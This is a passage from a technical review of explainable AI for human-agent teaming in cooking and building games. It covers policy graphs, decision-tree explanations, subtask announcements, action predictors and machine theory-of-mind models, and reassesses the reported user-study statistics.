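Of the explanations considered so far, the policy graph comes closest to showing a teammate what will happen next. For an agent in one recorded state, it gives a list of actions that lead to delivering soup: interact, right, down, interact. But the method builds this list by choosing, at each step, the possible next state in which delivery is most likely, so the list describes a favourable route and the agent may well take another. A second version samples routes according to their probabilities and includes those that fail, which gives a more accurate picture but leaves the human with many possible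 futures to read. The graph also cannot give a useful answer for a state it has never recorded. In one game, the agent reached such a state while holding soup beside the serving window, and alternated between interacting with an onion on the counter and turning around.

### Putting explanations into ordinary sentences

The graph's answers are awkward to read. Its answer to why the agent interacts consists of the purpose "furthering desire_to_service" and a 0.99 probability of an expected increase of 0.01. A language model could turn this into "I'm picking up the soup so that I can deliver it", which a player would understand immediately. But that sentence would leave out the intention's 0.82 probability and present a statistical guess as the agent's own reason.

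An explanation of this sort is faithful if it matches what drives the policy's choices. When a language model writes the explanation from a separate model of the agent, such as a graph or a decision tree, the graph or tree may misrepresent the policy, and the explanation may misrepresent the graph or tree. The automatic check of CoRI's sentences tested only whether they matched the planned movement, which was enough for a robot that followed its plan. For a reactive policy, an explanation could score perfectly on the same check and still be false.

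Researchers can test the explanation directly against the policy. Suppose the explanation is "I'm fetching a dish because the soup is ready". They can change the state so that the soup is not ready, keep everything else the same, and run the policy again. If the agent still fetches the dish, the stated reason was wrong, or at least incomplete. Ratings from human readers cannot replace this test, because people may find a false reason convincing. Even an explanation that passes covers only the current choice, so the teammate still has to work out where the agent will go once it has the dish.

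### Explanations during joint work

None of the people in the experiments above had to work with the agent they were trying to understand. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) describes two studies in Minecraft, a game in which players collect materials and build with them. The first measured what people understood, and the second whether understanding helped them build a house.

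The researchers wrote the agent's policy by hand, as two small decision trees. One tree inferred what the human was doing, and the other used that inference to choose the agent's action. Each had only four possible outcomes, and the second tree changed as the building progressed. The explanations were therefore correct by design. The experiments tested how useful a good explanation is to a teammate, not whether anyone can extract one from a black-box agent.

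In the first study, 48 people each watched three sessions of about ten minutes. One session had no explanation, one had a status explanation (a short phrase describing what the agent is doing but not why), and one showed the decision trees with the active branch highlighted. Every two minutes the researchers blanked the screen and asked multiple-choice questions about the three levels of situation awareness.

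The explanations made no significant difference at level 1, presumably because people could already see both players' views of the game. At level 2, which here meant understanding how the agent made its decisions, both the status explanation (p < 0.05) and the tree (p < 0.001) helped. Only the tree significantly improved level 3, predicting what the agent would do (p < 0.05).

This is better evidence than the saliency studies that an explanation can help people look ahead. But the level 3 questions rather favoured the tree. They asked what the agent would do next, what it would do if its inputs were different, and which inputs would produce a desired action. Someone who remembers the tree can answer the last two without foreseeing anything in the actual game.

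In the second study, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience built a four-level house of 89 pieces with the agent. The agent could collect materials and craft some of the parts, but only the human could build, and the human could not send it messages. Each participant built the house once alone, then three times with the same agent, which they believed was a different agent each time. One of these three builds had no explanation, one had a status explanation and one had a decision tree, in random order. Half the participants saw explanations of both parts of the policy, and the other half saw only how the agent chose its own actions.

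Times for the solo house fell into two clusters, so the researchers divided participants into 17 experts and 13 novices. The results for the two groups went in opposite directions:

| | Novices (13) | Experts (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Status explanation | Faster than with no explanation (p < 0.05) | Slower with explanations of either kind, taken together (p < 0.05) |
| Decision tree | No benefit over no explanation, and slower than with a status explanation (p < 0.05) | As above |
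| Both parts of the policy shown, compared with one | No significant difference | Slower (p < 0.05) |

The decision tree gave people in the first study the best grasp of what the agent would do, but it did not help anyone build faster in the second. Paleja and colleagues suggest that novices found it too much to process while playing. They suggest that experts spent time reading it but learned little, because the agent had been tuned in a pilot study to be cooperative and already behaved much as an experienced player would expect. Experts were slower still with more information, which fits this account and the earlier calculation about forecasts, in which a display is worth less to someone who already guesses well.

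The groups were small, and the researchers separated novices from experts only after looking at the data, so another experiment might not find the same split. Even the "novices" had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. The result also doesn't show that explanations generally help beginners and hurt experts. An expert might have much more to learn from an explanation when the partner is strange, such as a self-play agent with private conventions, than when it was built to be sensible.

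Despite these drawbacks, both experts and novices rated the agent with the decision tree as more intelligent than the agent with no explanation, felt closer to it and rated their working alliance with it higher. A designer who relied on questionnaires would have chosen the decision tree, even though it helped neither group finish sooner. The status explanation, which did help novices, is simpler than the decision tree. A 2026 study tests similar messages in Overcooked, using spoken and written announcements of subtasks.

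### A policy that people can read

If the policy itself is a small decision tree, showing the tree explains the policy faithfully. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) tried to learn such trees by reinforcement learning, whereas the Minecraft study used handwritten ones. Their Overcooked agent chooses among larger actions such as "get an onion", and a conventional route planner works out the individual steps. The tree is large during training, which makes learning easier. An algorithm then removes branches that the agent can never reach and questions that an earlier branch has already answered, which shortens the tree without changing the agent's behaviour.

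Even this tree does not determine what the agent will do next, because each endpoint holds probabilities for several actions and the agent draws one at random. Trees with a single fixed action at each endpoint would be easier to understand, but the researchers found that they did not learn to play as well.

They also show why a human might want to see how a teammate chooses its actions. In a ring-shaped kitchen, a person tried to pass ingredients over the middle counter to one of the agents Carroll and colleagues trained in 2019. The agent froze for about 80% of the remaining game, and the team scored nothing. When the person walked around the ring as the agent did, the team scored 40. The researchers had learned the agent's preferred strategy by playing with it repeatedly, which is slow and frustrating.

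In the main experiment, 50 people played several rounds with different kinds of agent. Some people could edit the tree between rounds to change what the agent did in a given situation. Teams with an editable tree improved significantly over the rounds and did better than teams that could only read it. But black-box agents were easier to train and led to better team performance than the readable ones. Every approach scored below a simple, hand-written cooperative strategy.

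These results are from 2024, and better training methods may have narrowed the gap since. They suggest that reading a policy helps less than being able to change it, and that an agent built to be fully readable may play worse. The most useful words in these trees for a teammate were perhaps the action names, such as "get an onion", which an agent could report without making the rest of its policy readable.

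## Building the agent so that it can name its current subtask

An agent can report that it is getting an onion only if some part of it represents "get an onion" in a form that a program can read. An ordinary reactive policy has no such part. Hierarchical reinforcement learning provides one by splitting the policy into two networks, one that picks a subtask and another that picks the atomic actions to carry it out.

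### A manager and a worker

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues built such an agent, HA² (Hierarchical Ad Hoc Agents), for the game Overcooked. They defined its subtasks by listing everything the game's "interact" action can achieve. A cook can pick up an onion or a dish from a dispenser or a counter, put an onion in the pot, take soup from the pot or a counter, serve soup, or put an onion, a dish or soup down on a counter. That makes eleven subtasks, and a twelfth, "unknown", covers waiting and anything else.

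On every time step *t*, the manager π_H takes the observation *o*ₜ and picks a subtask *z*ₜ. The worker π_W then picks an atomic action *a*ₜ to suit it:

*z*ₜ ~ π_H(*z* | *o*ₜ)

*a*ₜ ~ π_W(*a* | *o*ₜ, *z*ₜ)

The tilde means that each network gives a probability for every option and the agent draws one. The manager cannot pick a subtask that is currently impossible, such as putting an onion in the pot with empty hands. The worker receives the subtask as an extra layer on its map of the kitchen that marks where the subtask can be completed. The manager chooses again one step later, whether or not the worker has finished.

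The two networks train separately. The worker gets +1 if its next interaction completes the assigned subtask and −1 if it does something else, while the manager gets the usual 20 points per soup. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues expected this split to discourage the private habits that self-play agents develop with each other, because the worker gets no reward for its partner's behaviour and the manager does not control the movements.

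The readable decision trees that Paleja, Chang and colleagues trained in 2024 played worse than black-box agents. HA² seems to have avoided that loss in performance. With 24 human partners, a version trained on an FCP population scored significantly higher than an ordinary FCP agent with the same training time, and people preferred it in 65% of comparisons. Although it announced nothing, they also found it easier to understand, perhaps partly because it scored better. Both of HA²'s networks are still opaque, so a program can read which subtask the manager chose but not why.

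### Turning a choice into a sentence

In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) turned the manager's choices into announcements. (XAI means explainable AI.) They kept the original workers but trained a new manager by self-play in a single kitchen, Counter Circuit, which has a ring-shaped walkway around a long middle counter. During training, each copy of the manager also received its partner's current subtask, which a human partner does not output. This agent may therefore be a weaker partner for people than the versions Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested, which were trained with imitations of human players or with an FCP population.

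Announcing the manager's choice at every step failed in a pilot with eight graduate students. The game ran at ten steps per second, much too fast for anyone to read or listen to each message. The manager also changed its choice often, even while the agent was steadily doing one job. These changes may do little harm to the agent's play, since fetching an onion from the dispenser and fetching one from a nearby counter can both begin with a step to the right. But the students could not follow or react to the messages, and said they had concentrated on the game instead.

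The final system makes an announcement only when one of four triggers applies:

| Trigger | When it applies | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The human is on the agent's target cell or one cell away from its path | "Moving around you to [subtask]" or "Excuse me, I want to [subtask]" |
| Critical path | The team needs this subtask to make progress, such as adding the last onion to a soup | "I'll [subtask]" |
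| Distance | The agent has walked a set number of cells since the last announcement | "I'm going to [subtask]" |
| Subtask change | The manager has switched to a new subtask other than "unknown" | "Now I'll [subtask]" |

Suppose the manager picks "place onion in pot" when the pot already holds two onions. The critical-path trigger produces "I'll put onion in pot". If the human is standing in the way, the blocking trigger takes priority and produces "Excuse me, I want to put onion in pot". The system then stays silent for at least six seconds, during which the manager makes 60 more choices. In an 80-second game, the manager makes 800 choices and the system announces at most 14 of them.

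The subtask named in each sentence is the one steering the worker at that moment, so no second model is needed to infer what the agent is doing. The rest of each sentence is less reliable. "Moving around you" describes a route, but the worker picks its moves one at a time and stores no route. "I'll" and "I'm going to" refer to the future, but the manager's choice applies to only one step.

### Scores and improvement over four sessions

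In the main experiment, 38 people each played four 80-second sessions online. A control group of 14 got no announcements. Another 14 saw each announcement as text for four seconds in a bar at the bottom of the screen, and 10 heard the same sentences from their browser's text-to-speech voice. Most of the 38 participants were keen gamers, and on average they rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10.

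| | Control | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Improvement per session | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Bond with the agent (1–7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

Taken together, the players with announcements averaged 114 points, against 125 for the control group, or about 23 soups against 25 over all four sessions. The difference was not significant (p = 0.136).

Players with announcements improved faster, by 9.3 points per session compared with 4.6 (p = 0.087). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that announcements may speed up people's adaptation to the agent even if they bring no immediate benefit. But a slope needs a starting point. A straight line fitted to four sessions passes through the average score halfway between the second and third, so the line's value in session *k* is

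average score + slope × (*k* − 2.5)

For the control group, this gives 125 − 1.5 × 4.6 ≈ 118 points in the first session and 132 in the last, compared with 100 and 128 for the players with announcements. The players with announcements therefore improved faster but started much lower, and they had nearly caught up by the fourth session. The two lines would cross just before a fifth session, but there was no fifth session, and scores usually level off with practice.

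The announcements might have distracted people at first, until they learned to use or ignore them. Or the groups might have differed by chance, and the players who started lower had more room to improve. The text group's results offer some support for chance. Its line also starts about 17 points below the control group's, but several of its members said they hadn't noticed the messages until later sessions, so the messages are unlikely to have distracted those players at the start.

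The evidence for a difference in slopes is also fragile. In the three-page abstract that Fernandes and Sardinha published in May 2026, the control group improved by 5.4 points per session, compared with 4.6 in the full version, and the comparison with the other players gave p = 0.158. The abstract's test statistics imply that this analysis included 37 players, one fewer than in the full version. Leaving out one control player whose scores fell by six points per session would raise the control group's improvement from 4.6 to 5.4.

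With so few players, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in average score only if the true difference was at least 0.86 standard deviations, which is about 18 points, or nearly one soup per session. It would have failed to detect a difference of half a standard deviation about seven times in ten. The reported averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval for the effect of announcements on average score that runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4.

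The result makes a large benefit from announcements unlikely for experienced gamers playing with this agent in this kitchen, but it does not rule out a considerable loss. A loss would fit the finding from Minecraft that explanations slowed experts down.

### Why a spoken announcement might weaken the bond

After the last session, players filled in questionnaires with 13 scales. Testing that many scales is likely to produce some differences by chance, so Fernandes and Sardinha required a p-value below 0.05/13 ≈ 0.0038. Only the scale for the bond in a working alliance met this threshold (p = 0.003). It measures roughly how well a person feels that they and the agent get on as partners. The audio group rated the bond significantly lower than the text and control groups did, and those two groups did not differ significantly from each other.

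Fernandes and Sardinha attribute this to a gap between announcement and commitment. A spoken "I'm going to serve soup" is hard to ignore, and the player takes it as a promise, as they would from a human teammate. The announcement accurately reports the manager's current choice, but the manager chooses again a tenth of a second later and may pick something else.

Even a fairly steady manager could cause this problem. Suppose, for illustration, that it keeps the same subtask from one step to the next 98% of the time. The probability that it keeps the subtask for two seconds, or 20 steps, is then 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67. In about a third of cases, the manager would have switched subtasks before the human had done much in response to the announcement. Some of those switches would be harmless because the agent had finished the subtask. The six-second cooldown makes the others worse because the system cannot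 immediately correct an announcement that has become false.

In the last two sessions, a player in the text group noticed that the agent often announced one thing and then did another, and began to pay more attention to its actions than to its messages. A player in the audio group, who scored 120 in all four sessions, had expected to become more synchronized with the agent but felt that it blocked them more each session.

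These comments make the explanation plausible, but Fernandes and Sardinha do not report how often the agent abandoned an announced subtask, or whether players who heard more false announcements gave lower ratings. Another possible cause is the voice, which varied between browsers and operating systems. An unpleasant voice might have lowered the ratings even if the agent had done everything it announced. The text group's ratings may have stayed higher partly because people missed the messages.

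The planning agent that Le Guillou and colleagues tested in Overcooked displayed its intentions on the screen, and this had no significant effect on the working alliance. That is consistent with people minding broken announcements rather than announcements in general. But HA²'s written messages did not significantly lower the bond either, so the absence of a voice could explain both results. A better test would give the same voice and sentences to two versions of HA², one free to change its subtask and one that had to finish the subtask it announced.

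The bond result needs replication. The May abstract reported no significant effect on any questionnaire scale, and the full version does not explain why it now reports one for the bond. The ten audio players may also be unrepresentative, because all three people the researchers later excluded, for instance for failing attention checks, seem to have come from that group. The researchers had recruited 41 people and assigned them in balanced blocks of six, which should have put 13 or 14 in each group.

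### Making an announcement binding

Fernandes and Sardinha propose two changes to the agent. One is a commitment horizon, which would make the manager keep a subtask for more than one step, so that an announcement describes what the agent will do.

Committing to an announced subtask would probably make the agent play somewhat worse. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had the manager choose a subtask at every step because they found that it learned more efficiently and performed better that way within their computing budget, though they do not say by how much. Suppose the agent announces that it is getting a dish and commits to this for three seconds. A second later, the human, who is nearer, picks one up. The agent then spends two more seconds walking towards a dish that nobody needs, which at ten steps per second is as long as a soup takes to cook.

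A less rigid rule would let the agent drop a subtask that had become impossible or pointless, provided it announced the change. The agent would need a way to recognise a pointless subtask, and the cooldown would need an exception. A simpler fix would be to announce only choices that had already lasted about half a second. This would not restrict the agent's play, but the human would get each message later, and the agent could still change course afterwards.

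### Giving the agent a model of the human

The other proposal is to give the agent an explicit model of the human's actions and goals. One player wanted the agent to notice when the human was making a mistake and say "Get out the way", instead of reporting that it was trying to serve a plate. Another complained that they could not tell the agent to act differently. The HA² manager receives the human's position but has no estimate of what the human is trying to do. The 2026 manager could use such an estimate, since it trained with its partner's subtask as an input. But that input was always correct in training, and a guess based on a person's movements would sometimes be wrong.

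*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much an agent benefits from having a model of its human partner. The study paired 68 people with an agent driven by GPT-4o mini, a small language model, in a burger-making version of Overcooked. Each person played three games with an agent that had a model of the player and three with one that did not. This model of the player was a short written account of the person's habits and how the agent should adapt to them, which GPT-4o mini updated every 75 time steps. Some groups could exchange messages with the agent, some had messages in only one direction, and one had none.

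The human model did not significantly change people's best scores, but people felt that the agent with the model understood them better (p < 0.001). In simulated games with a rule-based partner, the agent had averaged 136 with the model and 115.5 without it, but with only ten games per agent, this difference could easily be chance.

Messages seem to have done more harm than good. The group without them had the highest average best scores, 177 without the human model and 181 with it. The group with two-way messages had the lowest, 164 and 165. Most people who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game, and players said that sending them added to their workload. They had to click buttons with a mouse while steering the cook with the keyboard.

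These results are from 2024, and a newer language model might understand the player better and respond faster. Players would still have to stop and click, though speaking to the agent might remove that need. Zhang and colleagues also found that players relied mainly on the agent's movements to work out what it intended, even when it sent them messages. A human model could still help by changing those movements, for example by making the agent leave the dish to a player who is already reaching for it.

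## Training an outside model to predict the agent's next actions

HA² can name its subtasks because its designers built it to choose among them. An ordinary self-play agent that has already finished training has no subtasks to report, but developers can record its games and train a second neural network on the recordings to predict its next actions. Wang and colleagues did this in Overcooked for an SP agent and an FCP agent. Their network predicts the agent's next three actions, such as "left, up, left", and the game displays them as arrows and icons on the kitchen. The predictor does not need the agent's network or reward function, and it does not change how the agent plays.

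Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also build their policy graphs from recordings, but a person has to choose the facts that describe each state and guess what the agent might be trying to achieve. The external predictor needs neither, though it predicts only the agent's moves, not their purpose, so the human has to work out that "left, up, left" leads to the serving window.

### Recording the agent with many partners

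An agent's moves depend on its partner's, so recordings with a single partner would not reliably show how it behaves with an unfamiliar one. Wang and colleagues first paired the target agent with a copy of itself to show how it plays under conditions like those in training. They then paired it with snapshots of other agents, saved when they reached 35%, 70% and 100% of their best reward. The idea comes from FCP, which also trains with weaker partners, but Wang and colleagues left out complete beginners because they assumed people would have at least basic skill.

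They trained five SP and five FCP partners, which gives 30 snapshots, or 31 partners with the target's own copy. Each pair played five games of 800 steps in every setting. The settings varied which cook the target controlled and whether the partner always took its most probable action, so there were apparently four. This matches the reported total:

31 partners × 4 settings × 5 games × 800 steps = 496,000 steps

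The simulated dataset amounts to about 28 hours of play at the speed used with people, and it seems to cover only one target agent in one kitchen. Wang and colleagues considered human data too expensive, and their experiment suggests why. Its 87 participants produced 860 usable games of 400 steps, spread over two agents and five kitchens, or about 34,400 steps for each agent in each kitchen. That is 7% of the simulated dataset.

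Fernandes and Sardinha object that this approach needs a lot of recorded data and a separate round of training, and that an agent that names its own subtasks needs neither. The recordings were fairly small, though. They covered 496,000 steps, about 5% of the 10 million steps each agent took to learn the game. Training the ten partners probably took much more computation, but they could be reused with another target agent in the same kitchen.

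### From ten past steps to three future ones

The predictor's input covers the last ten steps of the game, including the current state. It turns them into a forecast as follows:

1. A convolutional network, a type suited to images and grids, converts each state into a list of numbers. Wang and colleagues took this part from a separate FCP agent, so they could start from a network that already processed kitchens well without opening the target agent.
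2. A simpler layer converts the two players' actions at each step into another list. The predictor has no access to the move the agent is about to make, so zeros fill that place.
3. A four-layer transformer, the kind of network that language models use, combines the lists from all ten steps. The history can reveal, for instance, that the agent keeps trying to enter an occupied cell and is stuck.
4. An output layer gives a probability for each of the six possible actions, separately for each of the next three steps.

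The first forecast action is the one the agent takes on the current step. At five steps per second, the whole forecast covers 0.6 seconds.

### What is lost by predicting each step separately

Ideally, the predictor would learn which sequences of actions are likely. Let *H* be the recent history, *s*ₙ the current state, and *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ the agent's next three actions. Training would then adjust the predictor *F* to maximize the average of

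log *F*(*y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃ | *H*, *s*ₙ)

over the recordings. The logarithm is higher when the predictor gave a higher probability to the sequence that actually followed.

Wang and colleagues expected this to be hard to train because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. There are 6³ = 216 sequences of three actions and about 60 million of ten, and most of the long ones would never appear in the data. They therefore ignored the connections between the steps and maximized a sum of three separate terms:

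log *F*₁(*y*₁ | *H*, *s*ₙ) + log *F*₂(*y*₂ | *H*, *s*ₙ) + log *F*₃(*y*₃ | *H*, *s*ₙ)

Each term involves only six options. Wang and colleagues describe the result as an approximate solution and a baseline.

This shortcut can predict a path that the agent never takes. Suppose an agent is heading for a cell two steps to the left and one step up, and is equally likely to go left-left-up, left-up-left or up-left-left. At each step, the probability of "left" is two thirds, so the best guess for each step separately is "left". The arrows on the screen would then show left-left-left, which the agent never does, and end in a cell that it never enters.

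Per-step accuracy, the share of single actions that are right, favours this impossible forecast over a possible one:

| Forecast | Per-step accuracy | Whole-sequence accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| left-left-left | 67% | 0% |
| left-left-up | 56% | 33% |

This cannot happen when one sequence has a probability above one half, because every action in that sequence then also has a probability above one half, and the separate guesses reproduce it. Impossible forecasts arise only when the agent has several plausible routes and none has a probability above one half, which is also when a teammate most needs to know which route the agent will take.

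The exponential growth is a good reason not to treat every long sequence as a separate option, but it is a weaker one for three actions. With 216 sequences, the training data would contain more than a thousand examples of each on average, although some would be far more common than others. The predictor could also choose one action at a time and take its earlier choices into account:

*F*(*y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃) = *F*(*y*₁) · *F*(*y*₂ | *y*₁) · *F*(*y*₃ | *y*₁, *y*₂)

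Language models write text this way. Each factor again has only six options, and no information about the sequence is lost. In the example, once the predictor had chosen "left, up", it would give "left" a probability of 1 for the third step. Wang and colleagues used a plain output layer instead because they needed only fixed-length forecasts. Choosing actions one at a time would have taken slightly longer per forecast, but with only three actions the delay probably wouldn't have mattered much, even in a game running at five steps per second.

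### How often the forecasts were right

Wang and colleagues measured the predictor's per-step accuracy first on recordings with AI partners it had not encountered in training, then on games with people.

| Kitchen | SP with AI partners | SP with people | FCP with AI partners | FCP with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 79.4% | 82.3% | 89.5% | 86.6% |
| Double Rings | 70.9% | 61.8% | 87.6% | 78.3% |
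| Double Counters | 73.7% | 65.8% | 85.4% | 76.5% |
| Matrix | 76.1% | 60.4% | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Clear Division | 73.4% | 77.9% | 91.4% | 83.1% |

The FCP agent was easier to predict in every kitchen. When the agents played with people, prediction accuracy averaged 80.3% for the FCP agent and 69.6% for the SP agent. The forecasts were therefore less reliable for the SP agent, which was also the worse partner and whose habits people presumably found harder to guess.

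All these figures are far above the 17% expected from random guessing among six actions, but random guessing is very easy to beat. An agent walking down a corridor repeats the same move, and an agent waiting for soup may stand still for several steps. Predicting that the agent will repeat its last action might be right quite often, but Wang and colleagues do not report the accuracy of this rule. *VS-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI models that take images as input can predict the next action in recorded human games of Overcooked, limits waiting to 10% of its examples. Without such a limit, a predictor can get a respectable score by always guessing the most common action.

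Per-step accuracy also makes a three-step forecast look more reliable than it is. If errors at different steps were independent, a per-step accuracy of *p* would make the whole forecast right with probability *p*³. For the SP agent with people, this gives

0.823³ ≈ 56% in Coordination Ring

0.604³ ≈ 22% in Matrix

The best case with people, the FCP agent in Coordination Ring, comes to about 65%.

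Real errors are correlated. If the predictor expects the agent to go to the pot and it goes for a dish instead, several steps will probably be wrong together. This concentrates the errors in fewer forecasts, so the share of forecasts that are entirely right is higher than *p*³. Whole-sequence accuracy can be as high as *p*, if the errors always coincide, or as low as 3*p* − 2 (zero where that is negative), if they coincide as little as possible. For the SP agent, it lies between 47% and 82% in Coordination Ring and between 0% and 60% in Matrix. The left-left-left forecast is at the lower limit, since 3 × ⅔ − 2 = 0.

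A forecast can be useful even when it is partly wrong. If the model predicts left-left-up and the agent goes left-up-left, the forecast works just as well for a human who only needs to stay out of the left-hand passage. But a single wrong prediction at a fork can send the human into the agent's path, and per-step accuracy treats both kinds of error the same.

### Why the agent was harder to predict with people

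Wang and colleagues write that accuracy fell with people in eight of the ten cases, but their table shows that it fell in seven and rose in three. One of those rises, for the FCP agent in Matrix, was only 0.1 percentage points. On average, accuracy fell by about 5 points for the SP agent and 6 for the FCP agent.

They suggest two causes. People play in more varied ways than the AI partners did, which leads to situations unlike any in the training data, and people also act more randomly. Better data could reduce errors from the first cause but would not do much about the second. If someone hesitates at a doorway and then steps through for no particular reason, no predictor can reliably forecast how the agent will go around them until they have moved.

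Accuracy fell most, by nearly 16 points, for the SP agent in Matrix, a complicated kitchen with several reasonable ways to coordinate. That fits the first explanation, since people may have settled on ways of working that none of the AI partners used. The results in Clear Division, where accuracy rose by 4 points for the SP agent and fell by 8 for the FCP agent, are harder to explain. Most teams there divided the work so that the players' routes hardly crossed, and in that case the choice of partner would probably matter little.

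The comparison with AI partners was also a fairly easy test. The predictor had never encountered the particular partners in the test recordings, but they were SP and FCP agents like the ones it had trained with. Some were much less skilled than a competent person, which could have made the target agent's behaviour in the recordings unusually erratic. This might explain why the agent was occasionally easier to predict when its partner was a person.

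One remedy would be to train mostly on simulated games and finish with a smaller number of games against people. This would take less than 28 hours of human play per agent and kitchen. Wang and colleagues did not try it, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy human data would recover.

### Machine theory of mind

Wang and colleagues call their predictor a Theory of Mind model. In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, proposed training a neural network to do something similar for artificial agents. They noted that people predict one another quite well without knowing anything about each other's neural activity. An observer might likewise learn to predict an opaque agent from its behaviour, without inspecting its internals or redesigning it. They hoped such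 observers would become an interface between machines and the people who have to understand them.

ToMnet is a network with three parts. A character net summarises an agent's past games as a list of numbers. A mental state net does the same for the current game so far. A prediction net combines both summaries with the current state to forecast the agent's next action, which object it will eventually pick up, and which cells it will visit on the way. The forecast of visited cells gives less weight to later visits, as the belief maps of Yau and colleagues do, but ToMnet estimates this forecast from outside the agent, after the agent has finished training.

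ToMnet trains on many agents so that it can predict the behavior of one it has never encountered. In one experiment, agents moved around small mazes containing four objects, and a fifth of the agents were penalized so heavily for each step that they usually took the nearest object. When an agent had made a long trip to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for orange again from almost anywhere in a new maze. When an agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted, with less confidence, that it would take something nearby again. A single past game could therefore help to show whether an agent preferred an object or took it because it was close. The human in the narrow passage faces the same problem when the robot takes the upper route.

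Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained ToMnet on 120 deep reinforcement learning agents and tested it on 120 others. Some agents could not see the maze, some saw only the cells around them and had no memory, and some had limited sight but did have memory. ToMnet learned to tell these types apart without labels. It also sorted the agents without memory into two groups the researchers had not known about. One group explored the maze by following the wall on its left, and the other followed the wall on its right. These agents stored no plan, but an observer could still summarise their behaviour as a rule that a human teammate would find easy to use.

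The external predictor for Overcooked is narrower than ToMnet. It learns about only one agent, so it has no counterpart to the character net, and a new target agent needs new recordings and new training. It also produces no beliefs or desires, so the term "theory of mind" fits it only loosely. But it has to predict an agent whose next move depends on a human, whereas ToMnet's agents acted alone in their mazes. Wang and colleagues also tested whether showing people the forecasts during a game helped them, and found higher scores in four of the five kitchens.

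A ToMnet trained on a large population of Overcooked agents might predict a new agent's actions after a few games, which would remove most of the work of modeling each new agent. It would first need a lot of data, a limitation that *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) also notes. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends ToMnet to teams, with one model that can predict several types of teammate from different observers' viewpoints. But its observers are AI agents, which use the predictions to cooperate.

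### Forecasting the goal instead of the moves

Wang and colleagues suggest that a future predictor could predict the agent's current goal. This would also deal with the left-left-left problem, because the three possible routes in that example end in the same cell. The agent's destination is therefore certain, even though no route has a probability above one third.

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a network of this kind in Overcooked. Researchers list possible intentions in advance, such as picking up an onion from the onion pile, and the network estimates the probability of each one from the current observation. It learns from correct labels supplied by the game. An AI agent uses these estimates to adapt to its partner, but the same approach could display an agent's likely intentions in words on a human player's screen. Unlike the action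 predictor, it would require someone to write a list of intentions for each new task.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) presents a more ambitious model, which forecasts which of 24 destinations a simulated pedestrian is heading for. The model uses the pedestrian's earlier walks to estimate which places they like and which they believe are open. It then predicts the destination from these estimates and the path so far. Editing the estimated beliefs shows how the forecast would change if the pedestrian believed something else. For example, marking a café as closed in those beliefs should lower the forecast probability that the pedestrian is going there, and such changes had this effect in the experiments.

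The model predicted the right destination for 36% of walks by unfamiliar pedestrians when given half the path and 57% when given all of it, compared with 4% expected from random guessing. Still, a label on the screen halfway through the walk would have been wrong nearly two-thirds of the time. A kitchen has fewer destinations, which should make prediction easier, but a cook's trips are short, which leaves less time to watch the cook before the forecast stops being useful.

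The estimated beliefs were less reliable than the destinations. In 76% of cases, the model correctly inferred whether a pedestrian believed a place was open. Always answering "open" would have been right at least 79% of the time, because each pedestrian believed at most 5 of the 24 places were closed. The model fell short of this partly because Doering and colleagues trained it to put extra weight on finding the closed places, which a constant answer of "open" would always miss. But removing beliefs from the model changed its accuracy on destinations by less than one percentage point. A display that read "it is going to the other pot because it thinks this one is full" would therefore need much better evidence for the belief than for the destination.

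### Forecasting with a short program

Another way to get a longer forecast is to guess the rule behind the behaviour and then run it. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, present a method called ROTE that does this. A language model reads a record of what an agent has done so far and writes many short Python programs that might explain it, such as "patrol the edge of the room" or "carry each toy to a chair". ROTE then gives each program a weight according to how well it matches the record:

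*P*(program | record) ∝ *P*(record | program) · *P*(program)

To allow for mistakes and randomness, ROTE assumes that the agent takes the action the program predicts with probability 1 − ε and splits the remaining ε evenly among the other actions. Suppose there are six possible actions, ε is 0.1 and two programs are equally probable at first. Each observed action has a probability of 0.9 under a program that predicted it and 0.02 under one that did not. If the first program predicts all of the agent's last five actions and the second predicts only three, the first becomes (0.9 / 0.02)² = 2,025 times as probable as the second.

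Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on agents that followed ten handwritten scripts in a grid world, and on ten people who acted out the same scripts in their own way. ROTE predicted the agents and the people significantly better than a neural network modelled on ToMnet, both one and several actions ahead. It needed only a short record of each agent's behaviour, whereas the neural network first had to learn from hundreds of recorded games. ROTE was not significantly less accurate than 25 people at predicting the scripted agents (p = 0.31 for one step and 0.17 for several), but with so few people, that is weak evidence that it was equally good. People were clearly better at predicting some scripts, such as patrolling the grid clockwise.

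Running a single program produces a coherent sequence, because each action follows from the state the previous action produced. But ROTE combines the predictions of several programs, so an impossible mixture could presumably still appear when two of them fit the record equally well. The first forecast is slow because ROTE has to write the programs, but later ones are fast because it only has to run the code again. A human could also read the most probable program and would learn more about the agent from it than from three arrows.

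However, the method has not been tested on a teammate like the SP agent. Some of the agents in its tests were scripted, which was ideal for the method because a short program produced their behaviour. The others were people and language models doing household chores. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may behave in ways that no short program captures.

### Forecasts made for the agent

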